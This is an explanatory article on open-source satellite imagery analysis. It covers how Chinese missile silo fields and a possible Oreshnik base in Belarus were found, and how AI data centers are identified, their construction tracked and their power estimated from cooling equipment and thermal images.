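On 26 July 2021, less than four weeks after the Yumen story, Matt Korda and Kristensen announced that they had found a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, about 380 km from Yumen. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that work there began in March and that Korda and Kristensen identified 110 silos.

The third field became public on 12 August, when Rod Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* described at least 29 sites at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, where work had begun by mid-May. Lee works at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, but he used free Sentinel-2 images, the latest taken only three days before he published.

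| Field | Work began | First published | Detection delay | Sites in first report | Silos in 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | about 15 months | 119 or 120 | 120 |
| Hami | March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 4 to 5 months | 110 | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner | by mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | about 3 months | at least 29 | 90 |

(Writers use several names for these places. Lee calls the Yumen field Guazhou, and the Federation of American Scientists has called the Hanggin Banner field both Ordos and Yulin.)

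The later searches went faster because the analysts knew what they were looking for. Before June 2021, the only confirmed example was a training area with a handful of silos, and there was no public evidence that China was building hundreds of them. After the Yumen field was found, analysts could expect a large grid of domes or cleared plots 3 km apart. The images they needed to search were already in the archives.

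The table exaggerates the improvement, though. Hami was only four or five months old when Korda and Kristensen found it, so its detection delay could not have been longer than that. If China had started Hami in 2018, the same search in July 2021 would have produced a delay of about three years.

Lee's discovery also qualifies Lewis's view that nobody could have found Yumen without frequent, wide-area pictures like Planet's. Lee used Sentinel-2, so although wide coverage was essential, near-daily pictures at 3 m were less so, at least for someone who already had Yumen and Hami to compare with.

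Searching for a known pattern can fail if builders change the pattern. The builders used sheds and then rectangular domes at Yumen, mostly a longer type of dome at Hami, and round domes at Hanggin Banner. Only 13 of Lee's 29 sites at Hanggin Banner had a dome. He recognized the rest from their spacing and from the way workers had cleared and dug the ground. There was no publicly known missile unit nearby, so a search around known bases would have missed the field.

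Lee was less successful at predicting the field's final size. He expected at least 30 to 36 silos because the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, usually deploys launchers in groups of 6 or 12. The field now has 90. His minimum was not strictly wrong, but it would have led a reader in August 2021 to expect a much smaller field.

US intelligence may have known about the silo fields before the public did. On the day Lee published, Admiral Charles Richard, who led US Strategic Command, told a conference that he usually had to pay someone to do such work. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* quotes him suggesting that anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China "keep looking". Analysts kept looking, but by late 2021 they had found no other dome complex on this scale, and the 2026 estimate still lists three fields.

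### The wind farm theory

Some commentators, including some in the Chinese media, suggested that the sites near Yumen were a wind farm. Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China’s offensive nuclear strategy* argues that the domes are just as likely to cover turbine foundations, that the sites are much closer together than the 10 km it considers normal between silos, and that a large silo force would contradict Chinese military doctrine.

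James Lewis, an engineer who analyzes satellite images, looked at a year of pictures and found a very large wind farm under construction in the same area as the silos, according to Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?*. The Federation of American Scientists also saw some evidence of turbines going up between the silos at Yumen, and noted that some American ICBM silos have turbines close by. A wind farm in the area is therefore not evidence against silos.

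In June 2021 the evidence for silos was good but indirect. The domes matched the ones at Jilantai, and a few images showed a round excavation before the dome went up, although turbine foundations are often round too. Trenches, apparently for communications cables, connected groups of ten sites to what might be underground launch control centers. In July, the radar company Capella Space imaged one of the domes. Radar can pass through fabric, and the image showed a lot of activity in the center, where a silo would be, but little that anyone could identify.

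The dispute over whether the sites were for missile silos or wind turbines became much easier to settle once the builders removed the domes covering them. By late 2021, they had uncovered at least 29 sites at Yumen. Each had what appeared to be a silo hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings beside it and an access road with curves wide enough for a missile truck. The same features had appeared at Jilantai. A turbine foundation would have had a tower or a place to bolt one.

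The Federation also examined actual wind turbine sites that looked like a silo field in coarse images. The turbine sites were much closer together, and sharper images showed structures far smaller than the domes at the suspected silo fields. US Strategic Command said it also believed those fields held silos, not wind turbines.

The objections from doctrine and spacing are weaker than this physical evidence because they concern what China ought to build. Liu and Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese military observers had made a similar argument, saying that silos would be too vulnerable to attack and that the technology was obsolete. Lewis and Eveleth agreed that silos are easy to find and hit, but thought this might explain why China was building so many.

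In July 2021 China's foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. The editor-in-chief of Global Times had urged China to "neither confirm nor deny" the Yumen report, arguing that leaving Western media to guess was part of nuclear deterrence.

### What is in the silos

Satellite images showed where the sites were, how many there were and how fast the work was going. By the end of 2021, they also showed that the sites were very likely silos. Analysts had to infer which missiles China would put in the silos and how many it would fill, because the images could not show either.

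Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, a large new missile that can carry several warheads. An image of a dome doesn't show the missile type, so they relied on the Defense Department's remarks about silos for the DF-41. They were probably wrong, at least about the silos that China has filled so far. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the silos with older DF-31-class missiles (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

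A military parade in Beijing that September provided more evidence for the DF-31, as a vehicle carried a canister marked DF-31BJ. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military uses for silos. Kristensen and colleagues do not rule out that some of the silos will hold DF-41s.

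Other governments cared more about the number of missiles, and the two discoverers disagreed about it. Eveleth was neutral, while Lewis leaned strongly towards the idea that China was building more silos than missiles and would move the missiles around, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo to be sure of destroying all the missiles. The United States had planned such a "shell game" in the late 1970s, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. The layout at Yumen looked more like that plan than like any earlier Chinese missile base, and China had built decoy silos before.

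Analysts still don't know for certain how many of the silos hold missiles. If the Pentagon is right, China has filled at least 100 of the 320, or just under a third. The rest may be waiting for missiles, since construction continues at all three fields, or China may intend to leave some empty, and satellite images would look the same in either case.

The Federation of American Scientists has been unable to confirm even the first hundred. Kristensen and colleagues checked several types of images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields. If commercial imagery had a 5% chance of catching each loading, a hundred loadings should have produced about five sightings. Loadings may be harder to catch than that, because a crew could work between satellite passes or under cloud. There may also have been fewer loadings than the Pentagon thinks. Korda suggests the Pentagon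 relied mainly on other kinds of intelligence, such as human sources or intercepted signals.

Published estimates of China's arsenal do not show whether the silos are full either. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon's figure is in the low 600s. But they can reach their total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, so its agreement with the Pentagon's figure is not independent evidence that the silos are full.

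Analysts can learn more from images of the silos when they have other information to compare them with. In April and May 2024, the Federation saw that more than 30 silos at Yumen had covers too low for a crew to load a missile underneath. From the images alone, analysts could tell only that crews were doing maintenance. But American officials had told Bloomberg a few months earlier that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not work properly, so Kristensen and colleagues concluded that the crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids.

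China came closer to confirming the silos in the summer of 2026. In a state television documentary, Cui Daohu, an officer in a Rocket Force engineering unit, described building positions for missiles and called them the country's "strategic trump cards". *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, calls this the first public comment on the silo project by a source directly connected to the Chinese state since 2021. However, Cui did not name the missile. RT (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, suggested that his description fitted the liquid-fueled DF-5, for which China is building 30 new silos in mountains far from the desert fields.

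Analysts are still finding new construction around the fields. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026), published in May, describes satellite images of more than 80 pads, along with bunkers and communications sites. Nobody had publicly described the scale of this construction before, although researchers had been watching the adjacent silos for nearly five years. Analysts consulted by the reporters inferred from the pads' shape and location that they might be for mobile missile launchers or air defense batteries.

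### A missile base in Belarus

A more recent search began in December 2025, after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announced on the 17th that the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads, had arrived in his country the day before. He did not say where. A Reuters journalist asked Lewis, who searched for the site with Eveleth and Michael Duitsman, another Middlebury researcher.

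The Oreshnik missile travels on a truck and needs no silo, so there were no domes to look for. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis describe using Lukashenko's statements to narrow the search. They started with old Soviet bases for a similar missile, but Belarus has only 15 of those and Lukashenko had mentioned about thirty candidates, so they added disused airfields. He had also said that he preferred somewhere near the border with Russia's Smolensk region, which pointed to the Mogilev region, and that workers had prepared the site unusually quickly.

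Lukashenko denied that the missiles were near Slutsk, where earlier press reports had placed them. He could have been lying to hide the base, so the team needed better evidence than his word.

They found it at Krichev-6, an abandoned Soviet airfield less than 5 km from the Russian border. A small lumber mill had occupied the site until the summer. Planet's images showed that workers began demolishing most of its buildings and clearing the ground between 4 and 14 August 2025. They put up new buildings inside a secure perimeter across the old runway, which made it very unlikely that Russia meant to use the site for aircraft.

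The most important clue was a completely rebuilt railhead. Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces have similar railheads at their bases, while army units with shorter-range missiles generally do not. The team compared the rebuilt railhead with a picture of one of these bases, near Vypolzovo. The fenced area was only about 0.035 square kilometers, so the team estimated it would hold two or three launchers rather than a full regiment of 12.

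*Reuters finds out where Russian-made Oreshnik systems may be deployed in Belarus* (Pavliuk and Petrenko, 2025) reported the finding on 27 December. If the finding is correct, the detection delay was about four and a half months. The search took little more than a week, even though winter cloud meant the team's latest clear, sharp images were a month old.

Lewis and Eveleth said they were 90% confident that Krichev-6 was the site. A source familiar with the matter said their assessment broadly matched US intelligence, according to a Reuters report cited by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The defense intelligence company Janes also identified Krichev-6 as the probable site, based on a November image that showed a possible launch pad.

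Better evidence came after publication. On 30 December, the Russian and Belarusian defense ministries released a video of an Oreshnik unit without saying where they had filmed it. RFE/RL's *Satellite Imagery Points To Possible Russian Oreshnik Missile Site In Belarus* matched the video to the airfield using a Planet image from 9 February 2026. The image also showed six vehicles matching those in the video in size and proportions. Eveleth thought that at least two, and maybe three, were probably launchers. His count agrees with the team's December estimate, although he had helped make that estimate. Ivan Kirichevskiy, a Ukrainian weapons expert, warned that Russia could have built the whole position as a decoy.

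## How a data center is found and told apart from a warehouse

Analysts looking for AI data centers have a large advantage over those who looked for camps and silos, because most of the builders don't mind being noticed. Companies announce their projects to investors and customers, and they usually have to apply to local governments for permits. A silo dome in the desert is distinctive, but a data center is hard to recognize because it is a very large box with a flat roof, like most warehouses and many factories.

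### From a news story to a building

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with written sources before turning to satellite images. They learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other firms' databases and an earlier list of their own. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already on that list, and the data firm Aterio had reported another Texas site, Goodnight.

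Work on one site sometimes leads to the discovery of another nearby. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, the researchers noticed new sites belonging to Microsoft and to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

Epoch AI describes step by step how it searched Madison County, Mississippi, for Amazon data centers. The researchers had learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County, but they had no exact location. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometers. At Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution, it fills about nine computer screens, compared with 8,000 for Xinjiang, so one person can look over all of it in a couple of minutes. Even at 30 cm, a full search would take less than a week.

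The researchers viewed satellite images of a large part of the county in Google Earth and saw a big patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could have been data centers. They compared a sharper image of these buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The designs matched, so they added the site to their database as Amazon's.

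Companies that build many data centers tend to reuse a design, so each site analysts identify makes the company's next one easier to recognize. Decker Eveleth recognized the Yumen silo field in much the same way, by comparing it with the shelters at Jilantai.

But the Madison County search was an easy test, because the researchers already knew the owner, the county and the type of facility. They only had to work out which buildings were the data center. If they had found the same clearing without a report, they would have had to consider every company that builds large buildings, including Amazon, which also builds many warehouses. And if the owner had never built a data center before, they would have had no earlier design to compare the buildings with.

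When images don't settle the location, Epoch AI's researchers return to text and use AI tools to look for a more precise address. In the United States they often find one in an air quality permit, which data centers normally need because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit applications can also include the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Construction tenders served much the same purpose in research on the Xinjiang camps. But the rules on publishing permits vary between local governments and even more between countries, so an analyst working on a site abroad may not have any.

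### Cooling units, generators and a substation

Epoch AI tells a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation around the candidate building. None of these is conclusive alone, since factories can have substations and hospitals keep generators.

The cooling equipment is the most distinctive of the three because AI chips give off so much heat in so little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia cabinet a little over 2 m tall holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. A cabinet in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Nearly all the electricity the Nvidia cabinet uses becomes heat, and blowing air through the room can't remove it fast enough, so a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes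 the heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors.

Two kinds of outdoor cooling equipment are common. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with fans that draw outside air over its coils. From above, it looks like a shipping container with a grid of small fans on top. Each chiller at Abilene has 24 fans. A cooling tower removes heat by letting some of the water evaporate, and it looks like a larger block with a few much bigger fans. It works with a water-cooled chiller, which usually stands indoors. Most sites have only one of the two kinds, but xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has both.

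Backup generators keep the computers running if the main power supply fails. They usually burn diesel and stand in a regular row close to the building. The Federation of American Scientists describes them as thin rectangles, distinguishable from cooling units because they have no fans. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 generators.

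A substation converts grid electricity to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it is generally an open gray lot with steel frames, boxy transformers and thin metal bars. An analyst may see power lines running to it, but the cables between the substation and the data center are sometimes underground.

A warehouse can have the same pale, flat roof and enormous footprint as a data center, but around its edges it has loading docks and parked trucks instead of rows of cooling units and generators. The Federation suggests that a large building is probably a warehouse if only trucks or loading areas are visible around it. It says that even the main hall of Colossus, one of the largest AI data centers in operation, might not be identifiable without the equipment around it.

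These descriptions come mainly from American sites, and some fail abroad. An analyst who expects a gray lot full of steel frames will miss a substation that is indoors. In China, Epoch AI finds that the substation is often inside a rectangular building, and the cables coming out of it may be the only clue. The Federation has also seen indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to put the equipment under a roof.

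A building next to a data center may have nothing to do with it. A white-roofed rectangular building northwest of the Ajman site in the Emirates houses a power station that belongs to the local utility. Someone who didn't know this could mistake it for a warehouse or count it as part of the data center.

Cooling equipment is not always visible either. The standard AWS data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each cabinet. For now, an analyst who searched only for fans would miss some sites belonging to Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. Matching a building to a known design, as in Madison County, partly solves this problem.

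### What is visible at each stage

The Federation divides data center construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. The features that distinguish a data center from a warehouse mostly appear in the seventh stage. Until then, the images show a large building under construction, but there may be little in them to identify which kind.

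At the Ajman site, for example, the developer, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters, which would cover about a thousand Sentinel-2 pixels. The table compares the Federation's reading of the images with what Khazna had said.

| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units | Nothing yet |
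| 14–15 October 2024 | The outline of a perimeter and a line of disturbed ground | Work has begun, and the site will be operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 3 April 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east | |
| 21 April 2025 | No image | The "steel structures" are complete |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | A steel frame nearing completion | |
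| 13 November 2025 | Significant progress on the roof | |

Work may have begun more than five months before the October 2024 announcement, unless the yards in the first image belonged to a nearby housing development. That announcement described the state of the site accurately, but the Federation found that Khazna's April 2025 statement about "steel structures" did not. The image from 3 April doesn't quite prove this alone, because builders had another 18 days before the press release. Later images make the case much stronger, because they show thin metal supports only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", in which case the statement was misleading rather than false.

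Khazna also changed its schedule, saying in April 2025 that the first phase would be complete in December 2026, more than a year after the date originally given for starting operations. The new date is 26 months after the project was announced, which is within the normal range for a data center.

In August 2025, more than 15 months after the first image, the building was still an open frame. The Federation's description of it up to that point would also have fit a very large warehouse. The later image, from November, came from Sentinel-2, whose resolution is too coarse to show cooling units. Analysts knew the building was a data center because Khazna had told them.

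Before the roof goes on, an image of the foundations may show how the builders intend to arrange the rows of computer cabinets, and the Federation thinks analysts could use this to estimate capacity. The BuzzFeed News team had likewise studied the rooms of unfinished, roofless buildings in Xinjiang. This requires a sharp image taken during the right few weeks or months, and someone must have bought one or happen to find one in an archive.

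Builders may install cooling equipment very late. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed a data center in New Jersey that the developer DataOne built for the cloud company Nebius. Satellite images showed the shell going up remarkably fast, but the first chillers did not go onto the roof until September 2025, and the first 25 megawatts were ready around October. An analyst who waited for chillers before calling the building a data center would have had about a month's notice before it started operating. Sites built at a more typical pace may give more warning.

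The last stage, commissioning, leaves smaller traces. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so the blades of a turning fan can leave colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings are operating. Cars alone would be weak evidence, because they show only that people are on site. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* finds smears on only a few fans and construction equipment still on the site, so it places the data center in the final phase of construction and counts its computing capacity as zero.

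### Checking whether projects are late

Analysts can also use the stages of construction to check whether a company is likely to meet its deadline. On 16 April 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of the US data center projects due for completion that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The figure came from SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images.

SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes how the company estimates when a project will open. It records when workers clear the land and when the first structure appears, then uses how long earlier projects took to open after each of those points. At a site called DC01, SynMax first saw land clearing on 3 September 2025 and a structure on 3 March 2026. On 23 April the shell was still unfinished, ten weeks before the proposed opening date of 30 June. SynMax's median estimate for the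 opening was April 2027.

The newspaper's best-known example was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, intended for Oracle and OpenAI and due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that in early April, workers had cleared only six plots and begun building on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another site linked to OpenAI, in Milam County, only one building was under construction.

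OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule. The images are better evidence of how much was standing in April, but they can't show which schedule the companies meant. Developers often open a site one building at a time, and SynMax complains that they quietly move their target dates. SynMax sells this information to investors and energy companies, so it has an interest in the story.

SynMax says its analysis uses only observation, with no permits or interviews, but Tom's Hardware says the images were checked against permits, public statements and interviews on the ground. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* mentions a comparison with data from IIR Energy, an industry research firm, which may explain the difference.

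By August, SynMax had also made a forecast for 2027. IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts of US data center capacity to open that year, but on 4 August land clearing had not begun for about 20 of those gigawatts. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, so a typical site that started that day would open in February 2028.

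An empty field can also mean that a project was never serious. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis criticize a separate claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. Bloomberg based its figures on data from Sightline Climate, and SemiAnalysis argues that they gave too much weight to speculative projects. One such project, Data City, was supposed to have 5 gigawatts of capacity and open its first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but its objection is a fair warning to anyone who compares images with announcements, because a delay rate depends heavily on which announcements are counted as real projects.

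### How much of the world's AI computing has been located

Epoch AI's database covered 13 large sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. Epoch measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that the 13 sites together had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

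Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database grew from 75 sites on 4 August 2026 to 96 by late November. Together, the 96 sites can supply 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the power their computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

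The interval for the share of the world's AI computing that Epoch AI has located runs from less than a third to more than three quarters. It is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the capacity of the sites it has located and the world total, which comes from a separate database of chip sales.

The 46% measures how much computing the researchers have traced to a known place, mostly with some help from the owners. It is not the chance of finding an undeclared site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* calls the data centers hidden, but the researchers generally learned of them from announcements, news reports and other public sources. A site would be harder to find if its builder said nothing about it and persuaded others to do the same.

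The remaining 54% may not be hidden, because Epoch AI works through the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that began operating before 2024. Many data centers below 100 megawatts are not in the database, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. The earlier figure of 15% similarly came from a search aimed only at large facilities. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that a more comprehensive search would find more, but that small sites will leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. They also think satellite surveillance might fail for sites below about 10 megawatts.

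Coverage is also uneven between countries. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are American, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance it. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data from when the list had 86 sites, includes only three in China. China almost certainly has more large AI data centers than that. Satellites photograph China as often as they do Texas, so the number is probably low because too few permits and company statements are available.

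### Doubts about satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation's summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also cites them for the claim that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and might confuse them with other industrial buildings. The paper suggests that cooling equipment may be the best way to tell them apart.

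The Federation replies that images are valuable for checking construction progress and visible equipment and for roughly estimating capacity, but it accepts that no satellite image can show the chips. Its own work supports this. The Ajman images cast doubt on a claim by the developer, and aerial photographs showed that xAI had more gas turbines in Memphis than its permits allowed. But in both cases, people already knew where the data center was and what it was for.

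The Federation largely agrees with the skeptics about finding unknown sites. It says satellite images are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because the buildings may be too generic. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. SemiAnalysis does use a computer model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images to check how much capacity is under construction, but it does not report in its article how often the model misclassifies buildings.

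Part of the objection has weakened since 2024. As companies fit more power into each cabinet, it is harder for them to do without outdoor cooling equipment, so a finished AI data center is easier to tell from a warehouse or an older data center. Epoch AI has also shown that analysts can estimate power from the size and number of the cooling units, though with a substantial margin of error.

The chips still have to be identified. Epoch AI usually infers their type from the data center's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 contains Google chips from that period. This is reasonable for a known company, but it wouldn't work for an undeclared site whose owner is unknown.

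Even for a declared site, outsiders often don't know who uses the computers. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and other owners, and the terms for a particular data center are often secret. A tenant may use all of a site or share it with others. Images of the roof can't show who uses the computers inside, and a construction permit may name only the building's owner.

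Analysts can learn a lot about a data center without knowing for certain who uses it. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, to 25 November 2021, and estimates that the site now has 237 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips. It names Google as the owner of the chips and lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks the user entry "speculative".

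## Estimating power from cooling equipment, heat and light

Epoch AI arrived at its figure of 237 megawatts for Google's Omaha data center partly by looking at the cooling towers. These are informative because a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat almost at once, whereas a steelworks stores some of the energy it consumes in the metal it makes. A data center drawing 100 megawatts therefore has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat continuously, or its chips will overheat.

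The owner therefore needs enough cooling for the computers to run at full load on a hot day. An analyst who can work out how much heat the outdoor equipment can remove has a rough upper limit on the power the computers inside can use.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI uses two formulas to turn a count of cooling units into an estimate of power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

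Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The capacity per cooling unit is the amount of heat, in megawatts, that one chiller or cooling tower can remove. Epoch AI's researchers estimate it from features visible in a sharp image, such as the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how these features relate to capacity.

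The cooling overhead is the total heat that the cooling equipment has to remove divided by the heat from the computers alone. It is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights also warm the building.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually calculated as the total energy a data center uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE is the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. It tends to be a little higher than average PUE because cooling takes more power on hot days. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. By that rule, a smaller company's data center whose computing equipment can draw 100 megawatts would draw up to 140 megawatts in total.

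The first step worked well in Omaha. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers beside one of the buildings, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. From this, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower.

The model's answer can be checked against a permit document, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The cooling industry treats every 3 gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The towers' capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 212 megawatts. The model's answer was less than 1% too low.

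But the permit only confirms how much heat the towers can remove, not how much power the computers use. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply an IT power of roughly 175 to 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building. Overheads can't explain a gap that large, but Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. An estimate from the image and the formula alone would have put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

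### How far off the estimates are

In principle, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's prediction, according to manufacturers' specifications, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a different figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

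That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the errors were larger before the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI's broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that would mean an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

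Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it used its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Because it evaporates water, a cooling tower can remove far more heat per fan than a machine that only blows air.

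Epoch AI could tell the Fairwater estimate was wrong because it was absurd. If the same kind of mistake had only doubled the estimate, the result might have looked plausible.

The model doesn't cover the standard AWS building, because that design has no obvious fans outside. It also gives a wide range for xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts.

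Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At an undeclared site, an analyst might have only the cooling equipment and perhaps a substation.

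### What a thermal image adds

A thermal image can help show which parts of a site are in use, unlike a count of rooftop fans, which is the same whether or not the computers below are running.

In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The site is like a warehouse full of computers that earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations. SatVu didn't name the owner, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 megawatts and is considered the largest in the country.

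The pixels in SatVu's thermal image of the Rockdale mine are 3.5 m wide, so rows of equipment show up separately from the buildings. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's claim that the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat signatures, which show which sections are active or dormant. This is plausible, because a transformer gets warmer as more current flows through it. But SatVu sells thermal images, and its description of this one gives no estimate in megawatts to compare with the mine's electricity bills.

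A SatVu executive said that thermal data shows activity "as it occurs", rather than weeks later in a report. The Rockdale picture was a poor example of this because it was probably about two years old. SatVu's only satellite before 2026 had failed in December 2023.

The temperature of a data center's roof is not a workable measure of its power, mainly because most of the heat leaves in warm air blown out by fans or in water vapor from cooling towers. A thermal camera instead records infrared radiation from surfaces.

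In a daytime image, even an empty warehouse can have a hot roof, because strong midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, or 40 megawatts over a roof 200 m on a side. If that roof is 10 °C warmer than it would otherwise be, it sheds roughly an extra 4 to 6 megawatts. This assumes that an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius that it warms, which is the minimum given by Andy Masley, a blogger who has written about the environmental effects of AI.

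A thermal image taken at night avoids most of the sun's effect, but the temperature of the cooling equipment still isn't a direct measure of power. The heat a fan carries away depends on how much air flows and how much the air warms. If twice as much air warms by half as many degrees, it carries away the same heat, but the equipment looks cooler. A tower that evaporates water may look cooler than a dry chiller removing less heat. Bare metal also gives off less infrared than a painted surface at the same temperature, so it can appear colder than it is.

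Comparisons are safer. If half the chillers in a row of identical units are warm and the others match the night air, about half are probably working. Pictures of the same site on similar nights could show it starting up. To convert the temperatures into megawatts, an analyst would need to know the site's load on at least one of those nights.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

A dispute in 2026 involved the same confusion between a warm surface and waste heat. *The data heat island effect*, by Andrea Marinoni of the Arctic University of Norway and colleagues, reported that the land surface around data centers warmed by 2 °C on average, and by about 9 °C in extreme cases, after the centers began operating. It reported warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km. CNN and other outlets reported that data centers were affecting more than 340 million people,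 which is the paper's estimate of how many live within 10 km of one.

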